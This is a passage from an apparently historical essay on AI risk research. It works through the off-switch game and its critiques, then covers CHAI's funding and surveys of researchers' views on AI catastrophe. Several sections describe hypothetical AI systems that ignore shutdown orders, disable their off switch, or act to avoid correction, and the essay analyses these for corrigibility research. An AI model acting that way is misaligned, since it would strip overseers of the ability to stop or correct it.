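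In an invented example, suppose the robot estimates that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a person who always judges correctly, she allows the good action and prevents the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 on average. The robot leaves the off switch alone because letting the person decide avoids an expected loss of 4.

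Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e* in either case. She allows the good action with probability 1 − *e*, which contributes 8(1 − *e*), and the bad one with probability *e*, which contributes −4*e*. Waiting is therefore worth 8 − 12*e*, which is more than the 4 from acting only if *e* is below one third.

| Person's error rate | Value of waiting | Value of acting | What the robot does |
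|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | Waits |
| 0.1 | 6.8 | 4 | Waits |
| 1/3 | 4 | 4 | Either |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | Acts |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the first row holds in general. If the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The proof relies on the familiar result in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. That result also explains why the robot treats a person differently from lightning. Lightning would switch the robot off whether or not the action was good, so the robot would learn nothing from the strike and would prefer to prevent it.

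This proof supported the claim Russell made in his April 2017 TED talk. It goes further than MIRI's work on the shutdown button, which sought to make an agent indifferent to whether the button was pressed. The uncertain robot gains from keeping the switch working and has no reason to press it itself.

The robot has less reason to wait for a person's decision as it becomes more confident. If it puts the chance of a good outcome at 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so it waits only for someone who errs less than about 2 per cent of the time. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

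Their model of human error was more favourable to waiting than a fixed error rate. They assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their model, a person allows an action of value *U* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a higher β means more random decisions. If β is 10 in the example above, she allows the good action about 73 per cent of the time and the bad one about 12 per cent. Waiting is then worth about 5.4, still better than acting, although she wrongly stops the good action more than a quarter of the time. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) thought this assumption was often unnatural and allowed any pattern of errors and any belief about the action's value. With the fixed error rate used here, the calculation in their proof also gives 8 − 12*e*.

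A designer cannot avoid the problem by making the robot extremely uncertain, because such a robot defers readily but does little useful work. In simulations the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified, and making it more deferential than that reduced its value more when it had many actions to choose from. Since capable systems choose among many actions, deference may make them much less useful in the cases that worried Russell.

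### What the proof assumes

The most damaging criticism came from Ryan Carey, whose work MIRI funded. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), he pointed out that the robot's reasoning is only as good as its model of what people might want. In his example, the robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on the person's preferences. In one case out of ten, a programmer's sign error makes the robot value the −50 outcome at +54. It then takes the risky option even if the person orders it to shut down. The disaster happens in 5 per cent of cases and lowers the average by 2.5, which the other cases can't offset because the robot gets at most 2 in each.

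Carey's robot is uncertain, as Russell required, but the possibilities it considers don't include the truth. Programming it to obey every shutdown order raises the average to 0.9 in the simplest version of the example. But if a faulty robot can find a route on which nobody has a chance to give the order, it takes that route. Carey preferred safety to depend on one small module that engineers could verify, since they could hardly verify everything the robot believes about human values.

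As Carey had argued, people need an off switch mainly when something else has already gone wrong. A commenter on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* replied that "every method can fail if you implement it wrongly", which is true but doesn't address this point. CHAI's researchers had proposed that a robot follow orders for a while and check whether its model predicts them. Carey thought people would still be unable to correct the robot if this check missed an error.

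Freedman and Gleave showed that the main results also require that asking for human feedback not reduce utility. In the first example above, the robot stops asking a perfect judge once asking lowers utility by more than 4. For the robot that is 99 per cent confident, the limit is only 0.2. If people had to supervise a fast system making thousands of decisions a day, the burden of answering it would probably soon exceed such a limit.

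CHAI itself later found another limit. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), co-written by Russell, dropped the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. In one example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting files. Only the person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely.

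| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even though the two have the same goals and the person is perfectly rational, the best plan for both includes sometimes running code without asking her. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the person more information, or the assistant less, makes the assistant defer less often. These results matter because a very capable system would probably know a lot that its supervisors do not.

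The philosopher Neth argued in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) that an AI might not value learning, and that even one that did might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. The original paper had mentioned a related difficulty. The person's decision is the robot's only source of information in the game, but a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed elsewhere and then decide for itself.

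The theorem holds under its assumptions, but these points show that uncertainty about human preferences is not enough to keep a system under control. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved that agents meeting some seemingly harmless conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can satisfy all of MIRI's requirements for accepting correction across a broad class of problems. It abandons the hope that deference would follow from one well-chosen objective and instead proposes several separate objectives, with safety ranked above the task.

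Other researchers have kept closer to CHAI's approach. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that the robot never learns the person's preferences in the version by Wängberg and colleagues, and offers a new model to correct this. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the robot's uncertainty and also allows for incomplete preferences, where a person ranks neither of two options above the other. Researchers were still correcting the first paper's assumptions nine years after it appeared, which suggests that it had given them a problem they could work on.

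### What the university made possible

Russell had told GiveWell in 2014 that the subject needed problems of this kind. Conn (2016) reported in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* that, at the launch, Russell hoped to recruit doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers and "start training the researchers who will take this forward". He could already supervise students and did not need to worry that an unfashionable subject would hurt his own job prospects.

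Dylan Hadfield-Menell was first author on both early papers. CHAI's *Spotlights* describes him as a fourth-year doctoral student, advised by Russell and the robotics specialists Dragan and Abbeel, whose research turned towards AI safety after he came to Berkeley. CHAI held weekly research meetings for graduate students, but the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning came out in June 2016, two months before the centre's launch. The centre expanded work that Russell's group had begun with other money, including grants from FLI and DARPA.

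Academic authors could also publish at the conferences their colleagues attended. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" appeared at the 2016 Neural Information Processing Systems conference, one of the main meetings in machine learning, and "The Off-Switch Game" appeared at IJCAI in 2017. MIRI had presented its paper on corrigibility at a workshop. "The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges support from the National Science Foundation, including a fellowship for Hadfield-Menell, although this does not mean that the agency had set up a programme on long-term AI risk. The 2020 edition of Russell's textbook covers assistance games, so the work could reach courses far beyond Berkeley.

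The centre had ties to outside researchers. Andrew Critch took leave from MIRI to help launch it and became its first research scientist in March 2018, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. CHAI held its first annual workshop in May 2017, and Neth later thanked audiences at the seventh for discussing his criticism of the off-switch game. Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly summary of research, grew out of similar emails within CHAI and became public in April 2018.

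A list of publications takes up about a third of the 38-page report by CHAI (2020). Earlier sections cover former members' work, student training, effects on other AI researchers and contacts with China. The next report, by CHAI (2022), covers July 2020 to December 2021 and includes the jobs that students and recent graduates had found. These are sensible things for a research centre to count, but a list of papers doesn't show how many AI developers used the ideas in them.

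The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a non-profit that Critch had also helped to launch, took on several practical jobs that a university apparently could not do easily. Open Philanthropy recommended $705,000 for BERI's work with CHAI, part of it for machine-learning researchers whom BERI had hired. It recommended another $1,126,160 so that BERI could help CHAI build a computing cluster and hire a part-time administrator to look after the cluster.

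### Money and people up to 2026

Open Philanthropy renewed its main grant in January 2021 so that CHAI could expand research and student training, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021). The grant was $11,955,246 over five years (a figure updated in April 2024), or about $2.4 million a year, more than twice the annual rate of the first grant. The renewal suggests that the funder was satisfied, though the grant still covered only about a third of the $7 million a year Russell had once thought the centre could spend.

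Open Philanthropy also paid for interns at CHAI through BERI. The grant was originally $500,000 over two years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative CHAI Internships*. It rose to $1,050,000 in May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*, which lists the funder under its present name, Coefficient Giving. These five grants total about $20.4 million, and there were others. CHAI thus depended for most of a decade on a funder that had made reducing the risks from advanced AI a priority. The five years of the main renewal, counted from the award date, ended in January 2026.

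*Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) described CHAI as a research hub for technical AI safety within the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research Lab. The report covers May 2022 to May 2023. In 2026 it was still the only one in the website's list of annual reports, so there is less public information about CHAI's more recent output. Selman was still on CHAI's staff page, *Our People*, ten years after the launch. A newer member was Emma Pierson, an assistant professor at Berkeley who also belongs to the university's programme in computational health.

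CHAI is no longer the only group at Berkeley with money for such work. Open Philanthropy has also supported the laboratories of Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt. Steinhardt, now a professor at Berkeley, took part in GiveWell's 2014 conversation with Russell as a graduate student. BAIR (2026), the Berkeley lab that houses CHAI, named AI safety among the subjects of its 2026 doctoral graduates, alongside robotics and computer vision. This is close to what Open Philanthropy hoped for in 2016, although the rapid progress of AI would probably have drawn students to the subject even without CHAI.

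## The dispute over what AI researchers believed

While Russell and his allies organised conferences and founded a centre, journalists and bloggers argued over how many other AI researchers agreed with them. Both sides treated expert opinion as strong evidence. In 2015 they mostly quoted a few prominent people. They also cited surveys, but these were less decisive than either side claimed.

### What the sceptics argued

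Early in 2015 a writer for *Popular Science* reported that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried about superintelligence, now or in the future. The website Fusion profiled Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu, and presented him as someone who knew the technology, in contrast to Musk and Hawking. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, pointed out on the blog Marginal Revolution that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers, and quoted Ng and LeCun instead. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), the blogger Scott Alexander complained that all these articles relied on the same few people.

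In 2015 Ng compared fear of killer robots to worry about overpopulation on Mars. The joke had a serious point about how to spend research effort. To make a machine safe, engineers need to know roughly how it works, and nobody knew how a superintelligent machine would work. Precautions for the wrong kind of machine would be wasted, and the people designing them could have been preventing harms that already existed. Russell answered that preparation takes decades, but starting early helps only if the work applies to the machines that people eventually build. Some of it probably does, such as methods for verifying software. But the 2015 research agenda also included work on programs that act only on what they can prove, and today's language models do not work that way.

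LeCun called the singularity "so far out that we can write science fiction about it". He also worried about hype, which he said had "killed AI four times in the last five decades", because funders cut research budgets when the field failed to meet inflated expectations. Warnings about superintelligence could do the same damage as exaggerated promises, since both lead people to expect machines that nobody can build. The risk of losing funding is a good reason to speak carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the danger is real.

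Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, wrote in *Live Science* that the enslavement or destruction of humanity by superintelligent machines was "purely science fiction". Polhemus (2015) reports in *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science* that Littman tested the idea of runaway intelligence against Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, and against the exponential difficulty of problems associated with human intelligence. His argument presumably resembles Dietterich's, in which a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more yes-or-no decisions. If computing power doubled every two years, even that gain would take twenty years. The argument is strong against predictions of an intelligence explosion from faster chips alone, but not against predictions based on better algorithms.

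Naam quoted an expert as saying that "smart computers won't create their own goals". Alexander replied that anyone who had read Bostrom would recognise this as exactly the problem. The expert's claim answers the fear that machines will rebel, but Russell's argument was about the goals that people give them.

### Alexander's counter-list

Alexander published his own list of researchers in May 2015 to counter the objection that no real expert believed in AI risk. By his account, people had first dismissed the risk because only "random Internet crackpots" believed in it, and they turned to the objection about experts after Hawking, Gates and Musk spoke up.

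He included only full professors at good universities with many highly cited papers, and well-respected scientists at large companies. They had to work in AI or machine learning and have made several strong statements about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI". Ten living researchers met this standard, and he added Turing and Good. He thanked people from MIRI and FLI for their help, so the list was not a neutral count.

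Because of the words "and/or", people who expected superintelligence without fearing it much also qualified. The table gives Alexander's account of the views of seven of them.

| Researcher | What he expected | How he regarded it |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | AI will probably succeed | Huge risks and huge benefits, so research should start now |
| David McAllester, Chicago | Machines will inevitably design better versions of themselves | "Incredibly dangerous", but early general AI will be safe enough to experiment on |
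| Shane Legg, DeepMind | Human-level AI in the mid-2020s | The risks start to matter in practice after that, and preparation might avert disaster |
| Murray Shanahan, Imperial College | Human-level AI is difficult, but superintelligence could follow very quickly | Both a threat to humanity's existence and an opportunity |
| Richard Sutton, Alberta | A significant chance of human-level AI within our lifetimes | The machines will not be under human control, and conventional humans will inevitably matter less |
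| Jürgen Schmidhuber, Lugano | An intelligence explosion within a few decades, if trends continue | Russell's concerns "seem reasonable", but machines with different goals will compete |
| Hans Moravec, formerly Carnegie Mellon | Machines surpass people by 2050 | Welcomes robots as humanity's heirs |

Sutton and Russell both took superintelligence seriously, but they wanted nearly opposite things. Russell wanted machines that stay under human control. Sutton warned that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries", and wanted laws and customs that would let people and machines live together. Moravec did not regard the end of human dominance as bad. The list is enough to refute the claim that no serious researcher expected superintelligence, but it is much weaker evidence that they were alarmed by it. Some of the evidence is also second-hand, because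 Alexander took Moravec's and Shanahan's views from booksellers' descriptions of their books.

Alexander worried that rival lists would make the field look more divided than it was. He thought the leaders of the AI risk movement agreed with the sceptics' two recurring points, that human-level AI was a long way off and that banning AI research would be foolish. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), written by people who wanted more research on the risk, predicted human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted to start early because they thought the research would take several decades.

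In Alexander's view, the sceptics and the believers both wanted a few bright people to start on preliminary problems, without panic or bans. His best evidence was the sceptics' own statements. Asked to clarify his position, LeCun said that even if an AI uprising was "very unlikely and very far in the future", people still needed to think about it and design precautions, as bioethics panels had done before genetic engineering came into wide use. Horvitz told NPR, the American public radio network, that expecting a virtual receptionist to take over the world was like expecting a kite to turn into a 747. But he also said that the stakes justified some work even if the chance was small.

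This useful observation explains how LeCun and Yudkowsky could sign the same open letter. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, reported it to FLI's readers as encouraging news. But a programme for "a couple of bright people" is so small that agreeing to it commits a researcher to very little. The two camps could accept it and still disagree over whether the subject deserved ten researchers or a thousand. Alexander admitted that they differed seriously over how soon to act. Those who expected a sudden jump in capability wanted solutions in advance, while others thought the field could deal with the problem when it came. He also wished he had seen more evidence that most researchers understood the possibility of a sudden jump. The agreement may not have lasted in LeCun's case, since *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) puts his estimate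 of the risk at effectively zero.

One reader, Harald K, objected that the researchers on the list had selected themselves. Many astrophysicists believe in microbes on Mars, he wrote, because people who find the idea plausible are more likely to enter the field. Alexander was willing to accept this, provided that the same critics did not also dismiss outsiders as ignorant, since that would leave no one they could trust.

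Grace (2017) pointed out in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* that a collection of quotations shows that many big names are concerned about AI risk, but not how many names there are in total. Finding out how common the concern was required a survey.

### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Donald Michie, one of Britain's first AI researchers, had already polled 67 British and American computer scientists in the early 1970s. Of those who answered a question about the risk of intelligent machines ultimately taking over human affairs, about half thought it was negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

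Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, mention this poll and report a larger one that they conducted in 2012 and 2013. A short version of their results first appeared in 2014. Vincent Müller was a philosopher who worked with Bostrom at Oxford. They asked respondents by what year there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence, defined as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They also asked respondents to assume that it would exist and to assign probabilities totalling 100 per cent to five long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

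They sent the questions to four groups. The last two columns of the table are average probabilities.

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 12% | 24% |
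| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 13% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 13% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom concluded that experts gave a 31 per cent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. But more than two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had helped to organise or host. The most-cited authors gave 21 per cent, including an average of 8 per cent for an existential catastrophe, a third of the figure from the conferences on general intelligence. That is still very high for an existential catastrophe, but the average is based on 29 people, and a few large answers could account for much of it.

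Non-response is another weakness. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI, refused to answer what he called a "biased questionnaire" and said that talk of imminent superintelligence was misguided. If many sceptics declined for similar reasons, the replies would overstate researchers' concern. To check, Müller and Bostrom wrote personally to 28 people who had not answered, and got three replies. The two from highly cited authors gave earlier dates than their group's average, which is mildly reassuring, but two replies are far too few to rule out bias.

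### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Etzioni tried to correct this picture. In March 2016 AAAI sent a single question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers it honours for sustained contributions to the field. The question, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty Fellows (41 per cent) replied.

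| Answer | Share | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

In September, Etzioni published the result in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline stating that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He argued that 25 years was "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so he counted everyone in the last two rows as unworried.

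Russell was one of the 54 Fellows who had answered "more than 25 years." He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. A person can believe that a danger is decades away and still want to prepare for it, as many people do with climate change. Bostrom himself thought the dates in his survey were too early, so Etzioni's reasoning would imply that he was not worried about superintelligence, even though he had written *Superintelligence*, a book about its dangers.

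They also compared the two surveys in detail and, FHI reported, found the results similar. The median most-cited author in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave an even chance of human-level machines by 2050, and only an even chance that superintelligence would follow within thirty years. Someone with those views in 2016 would naturally have chosen "more than 25 years" in the other survey.

Dafoe and Russell were right that a question about dates does not measure concern, but dates are still relevant to Ng's question of whether research should start now, and the 20 Fellows who answered "never" had presumably rejected the premise of Bostrom's book. Dafoe and Russell also somewhat overstated the experts' support for their position. They wrote that Etzioni's headline could as easily have been that 75 per cent of experts considered superintelligence "inevitable", but people can expect something to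 happen one day without thinking it inevitable. They added that more than half of Bostrom's most-cited respondents saw at least a 15 per cent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Since only 29 of the 100 people invited had replied, "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people.

On 2 November Etzioni wrote that he was delighted to find so much agreement. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said he had already apologised to Bostrom by email. He did not withdraw his interpretation of the poll.

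### What conference authors thought of Russell's argument

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, and four colleagues ran a survey that asked directly about concern. One of the colleagues was Dafoe, who therefore had a stake in both surveys and in the argument with Etzioni. The researchers invited 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (about 22 per cent) replied. Their sample avoided the main fault of Müller and Bostrom's, because people attend those conferences to present technical work, whether or not they are interested in superintelligence.

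Grace and her colleagues showed respondents Russell's argument about misaligned objectives, attributed to him and in the words AI Impacts uses to describe the risk. They asked whether the argument pointed at an important problem.

| Respondents' verdict on the problem | Share |
|---|---|
| Not real | 11% |
| Not important | 19% |
| Moderately important | 31% |
| Important | 34% |
| One of the field's most important | 5% |

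Seventy per cent of respondents thought the problem was at least moderately important. Stuart Russell's name may have raised that figure, since respondents would have known him from his textbook. A comparison with an unsigned version would have shown by how much.

Asked next how valuable it was to work on the problem now, compared with other problems in the field, 22 per cent of respondents said much less valuable, 41 per cent less valuable, 28 per cent as valuable, 7 per cent more valuable and 1.4 per cent much more valuable. Most respondents therefore accepted that Russell had found a real problem but thought other problems were more valuable to work on for now, which is roughly what Ng had argued.

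They were also doubtful about an intelligence explosion, which the survey defined as machines doing nearly all research and making technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Half the respondents thought the argument for it was unlikely to be right, 21 per cent gave it about an even chance, and 29 per cent thought it likely. The AAAI panel had expressed similar scepticism in 2009, though it did not count opinions.

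Respondents gave a median probability of 5 per cent that machines able to outperform people at everything would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that nearly half wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, and only 11 per cent a lower one. Grace summarises this as "broad support" for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments. The phrase fits the premises better than the conclusions, since 63 per cent thought work on Russell's problem was less valuable than other research.

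The answers about dates are a reason for caution about all these numbers. Some respondents estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median date for an even chance was 40 years away. Others estimated when machines could do every human occupation, and the median was 90 years. But a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the second date cannot logically be later than the first. When respondents instead estimated the probability of each within 20 years, the median was 10 per cent for all tasks and 0.01 per cent for all occupations. Many respondents evidently had no settled opinion before the survey.

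Individual forecasts were not especially reliable either. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues' published account of the survey, reports that researchers expected machines to write high-school essays by 2026, but students were handing in essays written by ChatGPT more than three years before that.

### The later surveys, to September 2026

AI Impacts repeated the survey three times. It ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The table shows when there is an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, based on all respondents' combined forecasts.

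| Survey | Respondents | Where they had published | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Two machine-learning conferences | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | Two machine-learning conferences | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | Six conferences and journals | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | Six conferences and journals | 2042 |

According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so the dates in the table are fairly comparable. The biggest shift, from 2059 to 2047, is harder to interpret because the sample changed in 2023. The date moved by two years between the first two rounds and by five between the last two, and the kind of sample stayed the same within each pair. The rapid progress of language models after 2022 is a likely cause.

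The gap between the dates for all tasks and all occupations was still there in 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, gives 2098 as the date for all occupations, 56 years later than for all tasks. AI Impacts could not fully explain the gap.

Answers about catastrophe need more care to compare because they come from two questions. The first, from 2016, asks about the long-run effect on humanity. Its median probability for "extremely bad" was still 5 per cent in 2022, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*. The second, which AI Impacts added later, asks how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 its median was 5 per cent and its mean 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public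 Event* (2026). In 2024 the median was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. Portfolio combines three versions of the question and reports that 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

The doubling of the median therefore reflects a change in answers to one question between 2023 and 2024, and the 10 per cent is not comparable with the 5 per cent from 2016. Müller and Bostrom's figures are not comparable with either series, because they defined machine intelligence by "most" professions instead of every task and reported means, which a minority of high answers can pull far above the median. These surveys are easy to misquote. Alexander later wrote in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* that 5 per cent of Grace's experts had predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome, when the median respondent had given it a 5 per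 cent chance.

Dietterich criticised the 2023 survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, arguing that framing questions in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that respondents answered two questions about such outcomes, drawn from four versions, and that the medians were similar, at 5 per cent for three versions and 10 per cent for the fourth. This shows that the exact wording mattered little, but it doesn't fully answer Dietterich, because all four versions ask people to estimate the probability of something like extinction, and few will answer zero.

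Non-response became a bigger problem as the survey grew. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10 per cent, of which it analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. It is hard to say which way this biases the results, though sceptics may have ignored the invitation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how large the effect of self-selection can be. People who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave an average probability of 50.5 per cent in reply to a similar question, though they were not AI researchers and answered about two years later.

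### How typical the senior endorsers were

The 2016 results could be far off because most of the people invited did not respond. Suppose the finding that 70 per cent thought Russell had identified at least a moderately important problem holds for all 352 respondents. If everyone who did not respond disagreed, the true share among the 1,634 people invited would be 15 per cent, and if they all agreed it would be 94 per cent. The true share is probably not near either figure. But even 15 per cent would be about 250 published researchers, so the *Popular Science* writer was wrong to say that genuine AI researchers were not worried, assuming that people who think a problem is important are at least somewhat worried about it.

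Russell's argument was thus fairly widely accepted, but few respondents thought the problem as important as he did. By 2013 he considered it possibly the most important question facing humanity, while in 2016 only 5 per cent of respondents placed it among the most important problems in their own field. Dietterich and Horvitz were closer to the middle of the sample. Like much of it, they wanted more research, doubted an intelligence explosion and thought catastrophe unlikely. They called the risk "very small" but never put a number on it, so their level of concern cannot be compared with the median respondent's.

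The surveys provide much less evidence about senior researchers, whose opinions were in dispute. Alexander quotes Russell as saying that senior people who had never publicly expressed concern were "privately thinking" that the field had to take the issue very seriously. The 80 Fellows who answered Etzioni's survey could have confirmed or refuted this, but he asked them only about dates. Grace and her colleagues invited conference authors of every rank to take their survey. The only remaining senior sample is Müller and Bostrom's 29 highly cited authors, who answered before the public debate of 2014.

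Researchers' impressions of their colleagues do not settle what the field believed. In a 2016 survey, more than half of those who answered the question thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when human-level machines would arrive, but respondents' forecasts varied enormously. Selman's claim that a "good fraction" of colleagues were worried is an impression of this kind, as are the sceptics' claims to speak for the field.

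The group whose opinion matters most has also changed since then. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its latest survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journals the survey samples.

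## Did endorsement from inside the field count for more than outsiders' arguments, and why?

By 2016 most of the AI researchers who answered Grace's survey accepted that Russell had pointed to a real problem, and donors were paying universities to work on it. Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Bostrom had described much the same problem years earlier, with far less effect on the field. The insiders' standing as AI researchers may explain the difference, but they also spoke when AI was progressing quickly and new money was available, and most of them made a milder claim than the outsiders had.

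| Person | What he endorsed | How likely he thought catastrophe | Institutions he used | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | A new aim for the field: machines that are unsure what people want | Likely enough to justify research now | His textbook, CHAI | Mainly Open Philanthropy; also FLI, DARPA and the Leverhulme Trust |
| Eric Horvitz | Long-running study of AI's effects, including loss of control | Did not expect loss of control | AAAI, AI100, the Partnership on AI | Horvitz and his wife, for AI100 |
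| Thomas Dietterich | Research on robust systems that stay open to correction | Saw no evidence that an intelligence explosion was likely | AAAI | FLI, from Musk's gift |
| Bart Selman | Safeguards such as provable limits on behaviour | "Not that big of a worry" | AAAI, FLI's conference | FLI, from Musk's gift |
| Nick Bostrom, an outsider | Great care over the goal of any superintelligence | Likely without such care | FHI at Oxford | FLI, from Musk's gift, among others |

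None of the four insiders gave a probability of catastrophe. Russell avoided the question at the policy panel in June 2015, saying that the answer depended on whether "we make it a threat", according to FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* Horvitz, Dietterich and Selman all doubted that catastrophe would happen, so their standing supported only a request for research. Comparing the insiders with Bostrom, an outsider, can't isolate the effect of standing, because his message was different.

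### GiveWell and the open letter

GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* is the best record of how the insiders' endorsement affected a funder. It came out in August 2015, seven months after FLI's open letter, as a "shallow overview" that GiveWell had checked less thoroughly than its usual recommendations. GiveWell had talked to MIRI's staff and Tallinn as early as 2011, so it already knew the outsiders' arguments. When it took up the subject, it first tried to find out why mainstream computer scientists had engaged with those arguments so little. It paused this inquiry when it heard about the San Juan conference, which it attended.

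GiveWell was unsure whether the letter's signatories meant to support research on loss of control, because it was only one of many items in the research agenda. If they did, their support was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they did not, they had signed without publishing any reservations, and the people best placed to examine the question were probably neglecting it. GiveWell took that, too, as a reason to err on the side of concern and invest in preparation.

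This reasoning raises concern whatever the signatories thought. The second half works as an argument about funding, since an extra researcher adds more where few others are working, but experts' neglect of a danger doesn't make it more probable. A good counterargument could have lowered GiveWell's concern. GiveWell asked senior computer scientists for one, looked for one at the conference, and found the objections it heard largely unconvincing.

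The insiders supplied little of the argument. GiveWell credited several of the main points to Yudkowsky and Bostrom and sent its readers to *Superintelligence*. The letter helped mainly by making the mainstream's earlier silence look less like informed rejection. For technical judgement, GiveWell relied on two much less famous insiders, Dario Amodei, a machine-learning researcher, and Steinhardt, then a doctoral student. Their lack of eminence mattered less because GiveWell could question them at length. Amodei helped it judge the signatories' credentials. Steinhardt contributed the argument that experience corrects a machine's false beliefs but might never show it that it has learned the wrong values.

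The budgets that GiveWell collected are also evidence that donors were not waiting for insiders. MIRI raised $1,237,557 in 2014, and FHI had a budget of about £700,000 in 2013. Open Philanthropy's first grant to CHAI came to about $1.1 million a year, so private donors had already supported an outsider organisation, MIRI, on that scale. The insiders added a way to spend such money inside computer science departments.

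### Presumed competence

People often accept a claim because they assume the speaker knows the subject. In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students identical articles attributed to different sources. An article on atomic submarines, for example, was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The trusted sources changed more opinions at first, but four weeks later the difference had disappeared.

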